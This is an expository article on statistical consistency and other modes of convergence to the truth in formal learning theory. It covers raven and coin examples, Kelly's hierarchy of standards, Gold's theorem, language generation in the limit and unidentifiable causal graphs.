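# Statistical consistency and other modes of convergence to the truth as standards for learning methods

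## What does it mean for a learning method to converge to the truth?

Statistical consistency is a standard for judging methods that draw conclusions from data. A method is consistent if its chance of giving the true answer approaches one as the sample grows, whichever of the possibilities under consideration is true. Frequentist statisticians, who judge a procedure by how often it would succeed over repeated samples, generally treat consistency as a minimum requirement for a justified method.

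Consistency is one of several precise senses in which a method can converge to the truth. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists study these senses in formal learning theory, along with which questions data could eventually settle and what kind of method would settle them. No consistent method exists for some questions, including certain questions about cause and effect. For many others, so many methods are consistent that some of them behave absurdly on any sample a person could ever collect. Philosophers including Kevin Kelly, Hanti Lin, Jiji Zhang, Konstantin Genin and Conor Mayo-Wilson have proposed other standards for such cases.

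### Ravens

The basic notions are easiest to see in problems that don't involve chance. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, splits a learning problem into three parts: a question with competing answers, the bodies of data an inquirer might receive, and a background assumption. One of Lin's examples, the easy raven problem, asks whether all ravens are black. The answers are yes and no. The data are a sequence of observations, each of a black raven, a nonblack raven or something that is not a raven. The background assumption is that if nonblack ravens exist, the inquirer would eventually observe one. This makes the problem easy because it excludes worlds where nonblack ravens exist but the inquirer never sees one.

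A possible state is one full way the world might be, consisting here of the true answer and an endless stream of observations. The inquiry itself need not be endless, because the stream records what the inquirer would see if the inquiry went on to any given length. A learning method is a rule that assigns to every finite sequence of observations either one of the answers or a question mark, which stands for suspension of judgement.

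One method for deciding whether all ravens are black returns "yes" until a nonblack raven appears and "no" from then on. If all ravens are black, its answer is always true. If some raven is not black, then by assumption a nonblack one eventually appears, say as the 5,000th observation, and the method's answer is true from then on. So in every possible state there is a sample size from which the method always returns the truth. This is convergence in the limit, which learning theorists also call pointwise convergence, convergence everywhere, or identification in the limit.

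The standard already excludes the sceptical method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) compares with the generalising one. The sceptical method returns "no" after a nonblack raven and otherwise suspends judgement. It never makes a mistake, but if all ravens are black it never answers the question, and so fails to converge in that state. Only a method that risks error, as the generalising method does, can converge to the truth in every state.

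After 5,000 black ravens, the generaliser's answer may be final or may be refuted by the next observation, and the inquirer cannot tell which. A stricter standard, uniform convergence, would remove this uncertainty by fixing in advance one sample size that suffices in every state. No method for the easy raven problem meets it. Suppose a method is meant to be correct after n observations in every state. In the state where every observation is a black raven, it must return "yes" after n of them. But in another possible state, the first n observations are also black ravens and the next one is white. The method receives the same n observations there, so it again returns "yes", which is now false. This argument holds for any n and any method.

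Pointwise and uniform convergence differ only in the order of their quantifiers. Pointwise convergence requires that every state have a sufficient sample size, which may differ from state to state. Uniform convergence requires a single sample size that is sufficient for all states. The difference matters because the learner doesn't know the true state, and so may not know how much data is enough if convergence is only pointwise.

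A single white raven refutes "yes", but a method can converge to the truth in the limit even when no finite record could refute either hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an ornithologist who knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Any finite record is consistent with both hypotheses, because the swans that don't fit could be the exceptions. Someone who held on to "nearly all white" until the data contradicted it would therefore hold on forever, even if it were false. A method that does converge is to start with either hypothesis and switch whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour. Because there are only finitely many exceptions, the majority colour eventually stays above 70% of the swans seen, and the method settles on the right answer.

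### One coin, fair or biased

An inquirer with random data is always in the swan-watcher's position. A fair coin and a biased coin can both land heads a thousand times in a row, so no record of tosses strictly contradicts either the hypothesis that a coin is fair or the hypothesis that it is biased.

The question of whether a coin is fair has two possible answers, "fair" and "biased". We assume that the tosses are independent and that the chance p of heads stays the same throughout. A possible state is now a value of p, and "fair" is true only if p is exactly 1/2. The state no longer determines the data, only the chances of the data. We therefore can't require a method to be right from some point onwards on every possible run of tosses, because it is logically possible, though it has chance zero, for a fair coin to land heads forever. The requirement has to concern the method's chance of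 being right.

One rule for judging whether a coin is fair returns "fair" if the proportion of heads after n tosses is within √((ln n)/n) of 1/2, and "biased" otherwise. After 100 tosses, the rule returns "fair" for anything from 29 to 71 heads. After 10,000 tosses the range is 4,697 to 5,303, a margin of about three percentage points on either side of a half, and after a million tosses the margin is less than four tenths of a point. The margin has to shrink to zero, or the rule would keep returning "fair" for some slightly biased coins no matter how many times they were tossed. It also has to shrink more slowly than the random scatter of the proportion, which is of the order of 1/√n, or the proportion for a fair coin would keep falling outside it.

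We can prove this with Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality. For n independent tosses of a coin with chance p of heads, the probability that the observed proportion misses p by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Suppose first that the coin is fair. The answer is then wrong only if the observed proportion misses 1/2 by more than the margin, √((ln n)/n). Setting t equal to this margin gives a bound of 2e^(−2 ln n) = 2/n². The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most 0.0002 at 100 tosses, and it goes to zero as n grows.

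Suppose instead that the coin is biased and p is a distance d from 1/2. The margin eventually falls below d/2. From then on, the rule can return "fair" only if the observed proportion differs from p by at least d/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is at most 2e^(−nd²/2), which also goes to zero. So for every value of p, the chance of a true answer approaches one. The rule is therefore statistically consistent, also called pointwise consistent to stress that each value of p has its own rate of convergence.

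*Sequential Nonparametric Testing with the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (2015) starts from the more usual test of whether a coin is fair, which fixes the number of tosses and an error rate α beforehand and uses Hoeffding's bound to keep the chance of calling a fair coin biased to at most α. If α is 5%, that chance need not fall as the number of tosses grows. A test that errs 5% of the time on a fair coin at every sample size is not a consistent method for deciding between "fair" and "biased", because its chance of answering "fair" when the coin is fair stays at 95% rather than approaching 100%.

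### Why the coin rule has no deadline

A coin with chance 0.51 of heads is biased, and the coin rule will eventually return "biased". But the margin shrinks to 0.01 only at about 117,000 tosses. Before that, 0.51 lies inside the band that the rule treats as fair, and from the second toss onwards the rule is more likely than not to return "fair". (On a single toss the margin is zero, so the rule returns "biased" for every coin.) At 100,000 tosses it still gives the false answer about two times in three. The chance of the true answer then rises quickly, to about 97% at 200,000 tosses. For a coin with chance 0.501, the margin shrinks to 0.001 only at about 16.6 million tosses, and the number of tosses needed grows without limit for coins closer and closer to fair.

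So the rule is not uniformly consistent. Uniform consistency requires that for any probability below 1, such as 95%, there be a single sample size from which onward the method gives the true answer with at least that probability in every possible state. No other rule for this question is uniformly consistent either, for a reason similar to the one for ravens. With a million tosses, a coin whose chance of heads is 0.50000001 is so close to fair that one could simulate it and a fair coin from the same random numbers, and the two would agree on every toss with probability at least 0.99. Any method that returns "fair" for the fair coin 95% of the time must therefore wrongly return "fair" for the biased coin at least 94% of the time. For a larger sample, the same argument works with a coin closer to fair.

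Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, state the general point that a method with a high chance of correctly inferring a sharp hypothesis such as p = 1/2 also has a high chance of error in nearby states where the hypothesis is false. *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (2012) makes the same point about whether the mean of a normal distribution is exactly zero. There too, nobody can bound the chance of error at a given sample size over all the possible states, so the inquirer has to settle for convergence in probability.

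### Settling down with probability one

Consistency concerns the chance that a method gives a true answer at each sample size taken separately. It does not guarantee that the method will ever stop making mistakes on a single growing record of tosses. Someone who keeps tossing one coin and applies the method after every toss may care more about whether the mistakes stop.

With probability one, whatever the true state, the coin rule eventually gives the true answer and keeps giving it. Probabilists call this almost sure convergence, and a method that has it in every possible state is strongly consistent. If the coin is fair, the chance of error at sample size n is at most 2/n². The chance of any error after sample size N is at most the sum of these bounds from N + 1 onwards, which is less than 2/N. After 1,000 tosses, then, the chance that the rule will ever again call a fair coin biased is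 below 0.2%. Since 2/N goes to zero, the probability of endless errors is zero. This is an instance of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which says that if the chances of a list of events add up to a finite number, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. The lemma also covers a biased coin, because the error bounds 2e^(−nd²/2) shrink geometrically and so have a finite sum.

Genin and Kelly use the same device to build tests with summable errors. They choose a margin for which Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error probability at sample size n by 6α/(π²n²). Because the numbers 1/n² add up to π²/6, the error probabilities over all sample sizes sum to at most α. Naaman's (2016) *Almost sure hypothesis testing and a resolution of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* shows that if the significance level (the permitted chance of rejecting a true hypothesis) falls suitably as the data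 accumulate, then with probability one the sequence of tests makes only finitely many errors. Common practice is to fix the level at a value such as 0.05, but under mild conditions any sequence of two-sided tests at a fixed level has a positive probability of making infinitely many errors.

A consistent method can fail to settle on the true answer. Suppose someone uses the coin rule but reports the opposite of its answer whenever a random device fires. At sample size n, the device fires with chance 1/n, independently of the tosses and of its own past. (Its signals count as part of the data, so this still fits the definition of a learning method.) The chance of a false report at sample size n is at most 1/n plus the rule's own small chance of error, so it goes to zero and the method is consistent. But the chance that the device stays silent from sample size N + 1 through 2N is the product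 of the terms (n − 1)/n over that range, which cancels to N/2N, or one half. Each doubling of the data therefore brings an even chance of another firing, and since the data can double without end, the device fires infinitely often with probability one. The coin rule is eventually right for good, so each late enough firing replaces a true answer with a false one. The method therefore errs infinitely often on almost every infinite run, even though its chance of error at a million tosses is only about one in a million.

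Almost sure convergence in a given state is therefore the stronger demand. It implies convergence in probability, because a method with a high probability of having settled on the truth by sample size n has at least as high a probability of being right at n. The device shows that the converse is false. The word "almost" allows a method to fail to converge only on a set of runs with total probability zero.

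Almost sure convergence implies convergence in probability, so if no method converges to the truth in probability in every state, none converges almost surely in every state. Genin and Kelly prove that, for independent samples and under mild conditions on the kind of data, whenever some method solves a problem in probability, some method also solves it almost surely. The conditions cover coin tosses and the usual continuous measurements. Under these conditions, the choice between the two standards affects which methods pass, as the faulty device illustrates, but not which problems can be solved.

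A standard of convergence can be weakened in more than one way. *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (2018) distinguishes three requirements implied by "probably approximately correct" learning, a criterion from computer science that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984: convergence in probability, convergence in all relevant states, and uniformity over those states. Statistical consistency keeps the first two and drops uniformity. When even consistency is unattainable, an inquirer can still relax the second requirement and accept a method that converges in some possible states and fails in others. The inquirer must then argue about which failures are tolerable.

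### From Peirce to Gold

The idea of judging methods by their convergence goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in the late nineteenth century. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, traces it through two of Peirce's examples. In one, an ancient Greek who has watched the tide rise every half-day tests the hypothesis that it always will, and provisionally accepts it. Peirce justified this by saying that the Greek follows a method which "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". Lin reads "must" as a guarantee covering every world compatible with what the inquirer does not doubt. On that reading, the tide problem has the same form as the easy raven problem.

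The other example is an urn holding an unknown proportion of white balls, from which somebody draws at random, replacing the ball each time. In an 1878 paper, Peirce asked only that the estimate be very probably close to the true proportion once the sample is large enough. The answer is a number, and no sample can be expected to give the exact proportion. Statisticians call an estimator consistent if, given a large enough sample, it very probably lands within any chosen distance of the truth. When the possible answers are separate, like "fair" or "biased", a consistent method very probably gives exactly the right one once the sample is large enough.

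Peirce's guarantee for the urn rested on the law of large numbers, whose weak and strong versions correspond to convergence in probability and almost sure convergence. Liszka (2019), in *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux*, notes that Jacob Bernoulli's weak law, published in 1713, allows the sample average to stray again after many draws. Under the strong law, which Émile Borel proved in 1909, the average eventually stays close to the true value with probability one. Peirce's 1878 phrasing, that "if we continue long enough the ratio will approximate towards a fixed limit", sounds closer to the strong law.

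The word "consistency" comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, made it a criterion for estimates, requiring that the formula, when applied to the whole population, give the quantity it is meant to estimate. Fisher's 1925 textbook popularised the version stated in terms of growing samples. It is unclear whether Peirce influenced the statisticians of the time.

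The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended the "straight rule", which takes the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the probability. According to *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry* (Genin 2018), he argued that, on his conception of probability, the rule converges to the true value if any method does. Rudolf Carnap replied in 1945 that infinitely many other rules do so too. In papers of 1963 and 1965, Hilary Putnam generalised the defence from estimating frequencies to investigating any empirical question. A method is reliable in Putnam's sense if, in every world that the background assumptions allow, it converges to an answer exactly when that answer is true. Mark Gold arrived at the same requirement in 1967 while studying how a learner could work out a language from examples, and called it "identification in the limit". Putnam had also considered how many times a method retracts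 an answer before it settles, and learning theorists have since used such counts to choose among methods that all converge.

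## Which stronger and weaker standards do formal learning theorists use?

Kelly's 1996 book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* ranks standards for testing a single hypothesis, from settling it with certainty down to reporting numbers that gradually approach a verdict. Convergence in the limit is near the middle. The ranking covers data that involve no chance. A hypothesis is a claim about the whole infinite stream of observations, such as "all ravens in the stream are black", so it is either true or false of each possible stream. After each observation, a method returns "true", "false" or a question mark.

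### Certainty

The strongest standard is decision with certainty, which Kelly and Schulte (1995) define in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*. The method may return question marks for a while, but on every stream it must eventually give a definite answer, and the first one must be true. For example, a method can decide with certainty whether at least one of the first hundred ravens is not black by returning question marks until it sees the hundredth raven and then giving the answer.

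Certainty of this kind usually comes with a limit on how many observations are needed. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, consider the case where only finitely many different observations are possible at each stage. If the data are sure to settle a hypothesis eventually, then some fixed number of observations settles it on every stream, so the method converges uniformly. With infinitely many possible observations, there may be no such limit. Suppose the first observation can be any whole number k, and the hypothesis is that the k-th raven after it is black. The inquirer will learn the answer for certain but can't say beforehand how many observations that will take.

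No number of black ravens establishes that all ravens are black, so no method decides that hypothesis with certainty. A method can refute it with certainty by returning question marks until a non-black raven appears and "false" from then on. Replacing "false" with "true" gives a method that verifies with certainty that some raven is not black. If every raven is black, both methods return question marks forever, as the sceptical method does.

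### Bounds on retractions

The next weaker standard limits how many times a method may retract an answer. Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, counts a retraction whenever a method has returned an answer and, after the next observation, returns a different answer or none. A method decides a hypothesis with at most n retractions if, on every stream, it converges to the truth and retracts at most n times. The generalising method for ravens, which returns "true" until a non-black raven appears, retracts at most once.

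The hypothesis that exactly two ravens in the stream are non-black requires up to two changes of answer. One method returns "false" until the second non-black raven appears, "true" until the third, and "false" thereafter. No convergent method can guarantee fewer changes. If only black ravens appear, it must eventually return "false". If two non-black ravens then appear, followed by black ones, it must eventually return "true", and if a third non-black raven appears, it must eventually return "false" again.

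A bound on retractions makes a stricter standard than convergence in the limit alone. Suppose a method begins by asserting that some raven is not black, switches to "all ravens are black" after ten black ones, and switches back if a non-black one appears. It converges to the truth on every stream of observations, but it may retract twice. A method that generalises from the start, asserting "all ravens are black" until a non-black one appears, also converges and retracts at most once. Learning theorists use such comparisons to argue for preferring simpler hypotheses. A bound can also let the inquirer know when inquiry is over, because once the generalising method has used its single retraction, its answer is final.

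Schulte also considers a bound on errors, meaning the number of stages at which the method's answer is false. This is far more demanding than a bound on retractions. A method can guarantee a bounded number of errors only if the data will eventually establish the right answer conclusively, and in that case an inquirer could wait until then and never retract anything. The raven problem can be solved with at most one retraction, but no method that solves it can guarantee a bound on errors. Such a method must at some point return "true" on a run of black ravens and keep returning it as the run continues. The first non-black raven may come any number of observations later, and every answer in between is then an error.

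Some questions can be decided in the limit, meaning that a method converges to the right answer on every stream, but not with any bound on the number of retractions. For example, an ornithologist might know that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. A demon who chooses the swans can show white ones until the ornithologist's method returns "nearly all white", as it eventually must, then black ones until it returns "nearly all black", and so on. The demon can force any number of retractions this way before settling on one colour for good. The method will stop changing its answer, but nobody can say in advance after how many changes.

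### One-sided and gradual success

The demon can defeat every method if the hypothesis is that only finitely many non-black ravens will appear and nothing rules out infinitely many. Schulte and Juhl give the argument using the hypothesis that there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle, but it also applies to ravens. The demon shows non-black ravens until the method returns "false", then black ones until it returns "true", then non-black ones again, and so on. If the awaited answer never comes, the demon shows the current colour forever, and the method never settles on the truth. If the answer always comes, infinitely many non-black ravens appear, so the hypothesis is false, but the method returns "true" infinitely often and never settles on "false".

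An inquirer who cannot decide a hypothesis in the limit may still be able to verify or refute it in the limit. A method verifies a hypothesis in the limit if it settles on "true" on exactly those streams where the hypothesis is true. On other streams it may do anything else, including switching back and forth forever. For the finitely-many hypothesis, a method can return "true" whenever the latest raven is black and "false" otherwise. It eventually returns "true" forever if only finitely many ravens are non-black, and it returns "false" infinitely often if infinitely many are. A method refutes a hypothesis in the limit if it settles on "false" on exactly those streams where the hypothesis is false. A method that does both decides the hypothesis in the limit.

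One-sided success guarantees the inquirer much less. A method that decides a hypothesis in the limit eventually settles on the correct answer, whether the hypothesis is true or false. If a method only verifies the hypothesis in the limit, it may alternate between "true" and "false" forever when the hypothesis is false, so its current answer of "true" may not last.

Some hypotheses cannot be verified even in the limit. One is that the proportion of heads tends to 1/2 as a coin is tossed forever. To defeat any method for verifying this, the demon first steers the proportion towards 0.6. If the proportion kept tending to 0.6, the hypothesis would be false, so the method must keep returning something other than "true" from time to time. The demon waits until the proportion is close to 0.6 and the method has withheld "true" again, then does the same with 0.51, 0.501, and so on. The proportion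 ends up tending to 1/2, so the hypothesis is true, but the method has withheld "true" infinitely often and therefore fails to verify it.

The weakest standard on Kelly's scale is gradual verification, which allows the method to return a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. A method verifies a hypothesis gradually if its numbers approach 1 on exactly those streams where the hypothesis is true. For the coin, it can report one minus the distance between the current proportion of heads and 1/2, which is 0.9 after 60 heads in 100 tosses and 0.99 after 5,100 in 10,000. These reports tend to 1 just in case the proportion tends to 1/2. They aren't probabilities that the hypothesis is true, because the report is 1 whenever the current proportion is exactly 1/2, even if the proportion later drifts away. Gradual success has no separate two-sided version. If a method's numbers approached 1 when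 the hypothesis was true and 0 when it was false, rounding them to the nearer end would give a method that decides the hypothesis in the limit.

### Open and closed sets of data streams

Learning theorists use topology, which studies nearness without necessarily measuring distance, to explain why each of these hypotheses falls where it does on the scale. They identify a hypothesis with the set of data streams that make it true, and count two streams as close if they agree for a long time before they differ. A set of streams is open if every stream in it has some finite beginning such that all streams with that beginning are also in the set. A set is closed if the streams outside it form an open set.

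A method can therefore verify a hypothesis with certainty exactly when the hypothesis is an open set, and refute it with certainty exactly when it is closed. "Some raven is not black" is open, because any stream that makes it true contains a non-black raven, and observing that raven settles the matter. "All ravens are black" is closed but not open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the axioms for open sets match obvious facts about verification. If evidence can verify each of several hypotheses, it can verify that at least one of them is true, even if there are infinitely many. It can also verify that all of them are true if there are finitely many, but it may not be able to if there are infinitely many. For example, observation can verify "the first raven is black", "the second raven is black" and so on, but never all of these claims together.

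The weaker standards correspond to sets built up from open and closed ones in more steps.

| Standard | What the set of streams must be | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision with certainty | both open and closed | one of the first hundred ravens is not black |
| Decision with a bounded number of retractions | a combination of finitely many open sets by "and", "or" and "not" | exactly two ravens are non-black |
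| Decision in the limit | a countable union of closed sets, with a complement of the same form | nearly all swans are white (rather than nearly all black) |
| Verification in the limit | a countable union of closed sets | only finitely many ravens are non-black |
| Refutation in the limit | a countable intersection of open sets | infinitely many ravens are non-black |
| Gradual verification | a countable intersection of countable unions of closed sets | the proportion of heads tends to 1/2 |

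A collection of sets is countable if one can list its members as a first, a second and so on. "Exactly two" combines "at least two", which is open, with "at most two", which is closed. The method retracts once when the data verify "at least two" and again when they refute "at most two".

A hypothesis can be verified in the limit exactly when it is a countable union of closed sets, and both directions are easy to prove. Suppose first that the hypothesis is such a union, as "only finitely many" is the union of "none", "at most one", "at most two" and so on. The method keeps a pointer on the first claim in the list that the data have not refuted, and returns "false" when the pointer moves and "true" when it stays put. If the hypothesis is true, the pointer eventually stops, because the data never refute a true claim. If the hypothesis is false, the data eventually refute every claim on the list,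 so the pointer never stops for good. Conversely, if some method verifies a hypothesis in the limit, the hypothesis is true exactly when, for some n, the method returns "true" at every stage from n onwards. For each n this condition defines a closed set, since a single later "false" or question mark refutes it.

Decision in the limit needs such a list for the hypothesis and another for its negation. The method moves a pointer down each list and outputs the answer whose pointer has moved less far. One pointer eventually stops while the other moves forever, so the method settles on the truth.

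Gradual verification is one step higher in complexity. "The proportion tends to 1/2" means that for every margin there is a toss after which the proportion stays within that margin of 1/2. For a given margin and toss, the outcome sequences whose proportion stays within the margin from that toss onwards form a closed set. "There is a toss" turns this into a countable union of closed sets, and "for every margin" turns it into a countable intersection of such unions.

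Kelly and Schulte study how this scheme changes when the method must be a computer program. For certainty and for success in the limit, a similar ranking applies, called the arithmetical hierarchy, which logicians use to grade how far a problem lies beyond computation. They also prove that a program can sometimes refute a false theory with certainty even though no program can derive all the theory's predictions. This is true of some theories that predict a definite observation at every stage.

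With random data, finite initial sequences of data no longer separate the hypotheses, so a different topology is needed. Genin and Kelly use the weak topology, in which two states are close if they give the data similar probabilities. They prove that a hypothesis is open in this topology exactly when, for every α above zero, some method settles on the hypothesis with probability one if it is true and, if it is false, has probabilities of wrongly accepting it that add up to at most α over all sample sizes. "The coin is biased" is open, but "the coin is fair" isn't, because biased coins can be arbitrarily close to fair.

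### The highest achievable standard

Learning theorists hold that a method should meet the highest standard on this scale that any method could meet for the same problem. Without a rule for which standard to demand, the scale would be of little use for judging methods.

In 1963, Putnam criticized the functions Carnap had proposed for measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He objected that other methods detect regularities in a wider range of possible worlds. Schulte restates the objection as a principle of decision theory, on which a method is unacceptable if another method converges to the truth in every possible world where the first does and in at least one more.

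On its own, that principle is too demanding. If a method fails on some data stream, one can change it to return the right answer for as long as the data follow that stream, and leave it otherwise unchanged. The changed method converges in one more state. So any method that doesn't converge on every stream can be improved. No method can decide in the limit whether there are only finitely many non-black ravens, for example, so every method for that question can be improved. The lower steps of the scale give such a question a standard that some method can meet.

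On a personal research page, Kelly compares the rule with theoretical computer science, where a procedure is justified by a proof that "no other method could do better". Schulte orders standards by feasibility and uses the order to grade problems, so that one problem is harder than another if its best achievable standard is lower. Lin gives a more guarded version, in which the best methods for a problem must at least achieve the highest achievable ideal of convergence, if there is one. This leaves room for other virtues to matter too.

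Two good standards, avoiding retractions and reaching the truth quickly, can conflict. In Schulte's example, emeralds are either all green, or green until a known date and blue afterwards. An inquirer who waits for the date can avoid ever retracting, while one who guesses "all green" at once has the truth from the start if the guess is right, but risks a retraction. There are also standards of convergence where neither is stronger than the other. Lin (2017), in *A General Theory of (Identification in the) Limit and Convergence*, defines a second sense of identification in the limit, which lies between pointwise and uniform convergence, and proves that neither it nor Gold's original sense implies the other.

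Which standard a method can meet also depends on the background assumptions. If an inquirer knows that there are either at most ten non-black ravens or infinitely many, the eleventh non-black raven refutes "only finitely many". A method that could otherwise only verify this hypothesis in the limit can now decide it with at most one retraction. Patrick Suppes, in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, describes this reliance on a scientist's prior assumptions as very Kantian in spirit. Critics of the rule doubt that a method is good enough just because it is the best available.

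### Gold's theorem

The best-known case in which convergence in the limit is impossible comes from Gold's 1967 paper on language learning. A language here is a set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. The learner knows a class of candidate languages that includes the target. It sees only strings of the target, one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every string of the target eventually appears. After each string it guesses a language, without being corrected, and it succeeds if its guesses settle on the target.

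If the candidates are all the finite languages, the learner can succeed by always guessing the set of strings seen so far, which is correct from the moment the last new string appears. Gold proved that adding a single infinite language to this class makes success impossible. Let the strings of the infinite language be s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The demon repeats s₁ until the learner guesses the language containing only s₁, as it eventually must in case that is the target. The demon then repeats s₂ until the learner guesses the language containing only s₁ and s₂, and continues in the same way. If the learner never makes the required guess at some stage, the demon repeats the last string forever and the learner fails on a finite language. Otherwise, the demon lists the whole infinite language while the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

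In 1980 Dana Angluin showed which classes avoid this problem. Each language in the class must contain a finite set of telltale strings, and no other language in the class that is a subset of it may contain them all. In Gold's class the infinite language has no telltale set, because any finite set of its strings is itself a language in the class.

Johnson (2004) describes how cognitive scientists have used the theorem in the debate about innate knowledge. Children seem to learn their language with little correction, so a child who guessed too large a language would have nothing to correct the guess. Some conclude that children must be born with knowledge that rules out such guesses. But the theorem implies only that no learner succeeds on every language in the class for every order of presentation. To draw a conclusion about children, one must also assume that they face a similar task.

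### Partial identification and generation

One response is a weaker standard, partial identification, which Osherson, Stob and Weinstein proposed in 1986. As Lin reports the definition, the learner must return the true hypothesis infinitely often and each false one at most finitely often. A learner can do this for Gold's class by guessing the infinite language whenever a new string appears and otherwise guessing the set of strings seen so far. If the target is finite, new strings eventually stop appearing, and the learner's guess becomes correct and stays correct. If the target is the infinite language, new strings keep appearing, so the learner guesses it infinitely often and never returns to a finite guess once a new string has ruled it out. However, the learner's guess may be false at any given moment, and this can happen infinitely often.

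Lin notes that even this weaker standard, partial identification, can't be met when two states with different true answers produce exactly the same data, because a learner would have to return each answer both infinitely often and only finitely often.

The other response keeps convergence in the limit but changes what the learner has to produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) is motivated by large language models, which have to produce valid new sentences rather than name a grammar. A learner generates from the target language in the limit if, from some point on, every string it returns belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the data. All candidate languages must be infinite, since a finite one would run out of new strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm achieves this for every countable list of such languages.

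Their example with whole numbers shows how much easier generation is than identification. The candidates are all evenly spaced sequences of integers, some running upwards from a starting point and some endless in both directions. No learner can identify every such sequence in the limit. The demon lists 0, then −1 and 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from −1 upwards", then adds −2 and resumes counting upwards, and so on without end. But a learner can generate new members without knowing where the sequence starts or whether it has a start. It needs only two different numbers from the sequence, because their difference is a multiple of the spacing, and adding that difference to the largest number seen so far always gives a new member.

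The general algorithm needs a better rule than generating from the first language on the list that fits the data. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a learner using this rule may get stuck. If a language that properly contains the target comes earlier on the list, it will always fit the data, and the learner may generate strings outside the target forever.

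Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a language critical if it fits the data so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. Each language before the target either contains the target or lacks one of its strings, and any that lacks a string is ruled out when that string eventually appears. Once all of these are ruled out, the target is critical, and every critical language further down the list lies inside it. After n strings, the algorithm generates from the last critical language among the first n. For large enough n, this language is the target or a subset of it, so every new string the algorithm generates is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that the algorithm only needs to be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate.

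If the learner has to generate strings from the target instead of identifying it, a fixed number of examples can again be enough. Suppose the two candidates are all strings and all strings of even length. No fixed number of examples is enough to identify the target, because any number of even-length strings fits both candidates. But a learner that has to generate can always be correct by returning even-length strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every finite list of candidates there is a number of distinct examples after which the learner can generate correctly, whichever candidate is the target.

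As the algorithm moves to smaller and smaller critical languages, it may lose breadth, producing strings from an ever thinner part of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this is unavoidable, and Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) took up the question in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. Full breadth, at least, is impossible in general. If the set of strings a learner could produce exactly matched the target from some point on, the learner would have identified the target, and Gold's and Angluin's results rule that out for most classes.

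Later work has tested how far the positive result depends on the details of the task. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that recognising when a generator's output falls outside the target is as hard as identification if the learner sees only valid examples, but becomes possible for every countable list if the learner also sees examples labelled as invalid.

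*GenLimitLib* (2026) considers a stricter task in which the learner must always propose a whole language from the list, and its proposals must eventually lie inside the target. The demon may mix the learner's earlier outputs into the data. With only three candidate languages, it can then defeat every deterministic learner, even one with unlimited memory. The three languages come from *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026), which shows that no learner that remembers only its previous proposal can succeed on them.

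## Why is a statistically consistent method sometimes impossible?

In Gold's language problem, a demon defeats every learner by choosing the order in which the strings appear. No demon controls random samples, but some questions still have no consistent method. Some of these questions are not identifiable, meaning that two possible states with different true answers give the data the same probabilities. An identifiable question may also have no consistent method if the states that make one answer true are packed too tightly among the states that make another true.

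### Two causal graphs, one distribution

Causal questions are often unidentifiable when experiments are impossible. Researchers draw causal hypotheses as graphs, in which each point stands for a variable and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly causes Y, relative to the other variables in the graph. The arrows cannot form a loop, so no variable causes itself.

The Markov condition links a causal graph to the data by requiring each variable to be independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Suppose rain affects accidents only by making streets wet. Then once we know whether the streets are wet, learning that it rained does not change the probability of an accident.

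Now let X be how much people exercise, Y how much they eat and Z how much they weigh, each measured in suitable units as a deviation from the average. In graph A, exercise affects both eating and weight, and eating affects weight. X has a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and variance 1), and

Y = 0.5X + e₁

Z = −0.4X + 0.8Y + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are normal errors with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of X and of each other. A unit of exercise lowers weight directly by 0.4. It also raises eating by 0.5, which raises weight by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the two influences cancel exactly. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

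Z = −0.4X + 0.4X + 0.8e₁ + e₂ = 0.8e₁ + e₂

Weight is therefore independent of exercise, although exercise is one of its causes.

In graph B, exercise and weight both affect eating, and eating does not affect weight. We can choose the numbers in B so that it gives the data the same distribution as A does. A normal distribution with mean zero depends only on its variances and covariances, so only six numbers have to match. In A, the variances of X, Y and Z are 1, 1.25 and 1.64. The covariance is 0.5 for X and Y, 0.8 for Y and Z, and 0 for X and Z.

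So in B, let X be standard normal, let Z be an independent normal variable with variance 1.64, and let

Y = 0.5X + bZ + e₃

where e₃ is again an independent normal error. The coefficient 0.5 gives the right covariance of X and Y. The covariance of Y and Z is 1.64b, which must equal 0.8, so b is 0.8/1.64, or about 0.49. The variance of Y is then 0.25 from X, about 0.39 from Z, and the variance of e₃. For the total to be 1.25, the error variance must be about 0.61. All six numbers now agree, and the two joint distributions are identical.

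Both states satisfy the Markov condition. Graph A implies no independencies, since an arrow joins every pair of variables. Graph B implies that X and Z are independent, which they are.

The two states differ in the effect of an intervention. Making people eat one unit more would raise their weight by 0.8 in A but not change it in B, so a doctor who wants to know whether diets work needs to know which graph is right.

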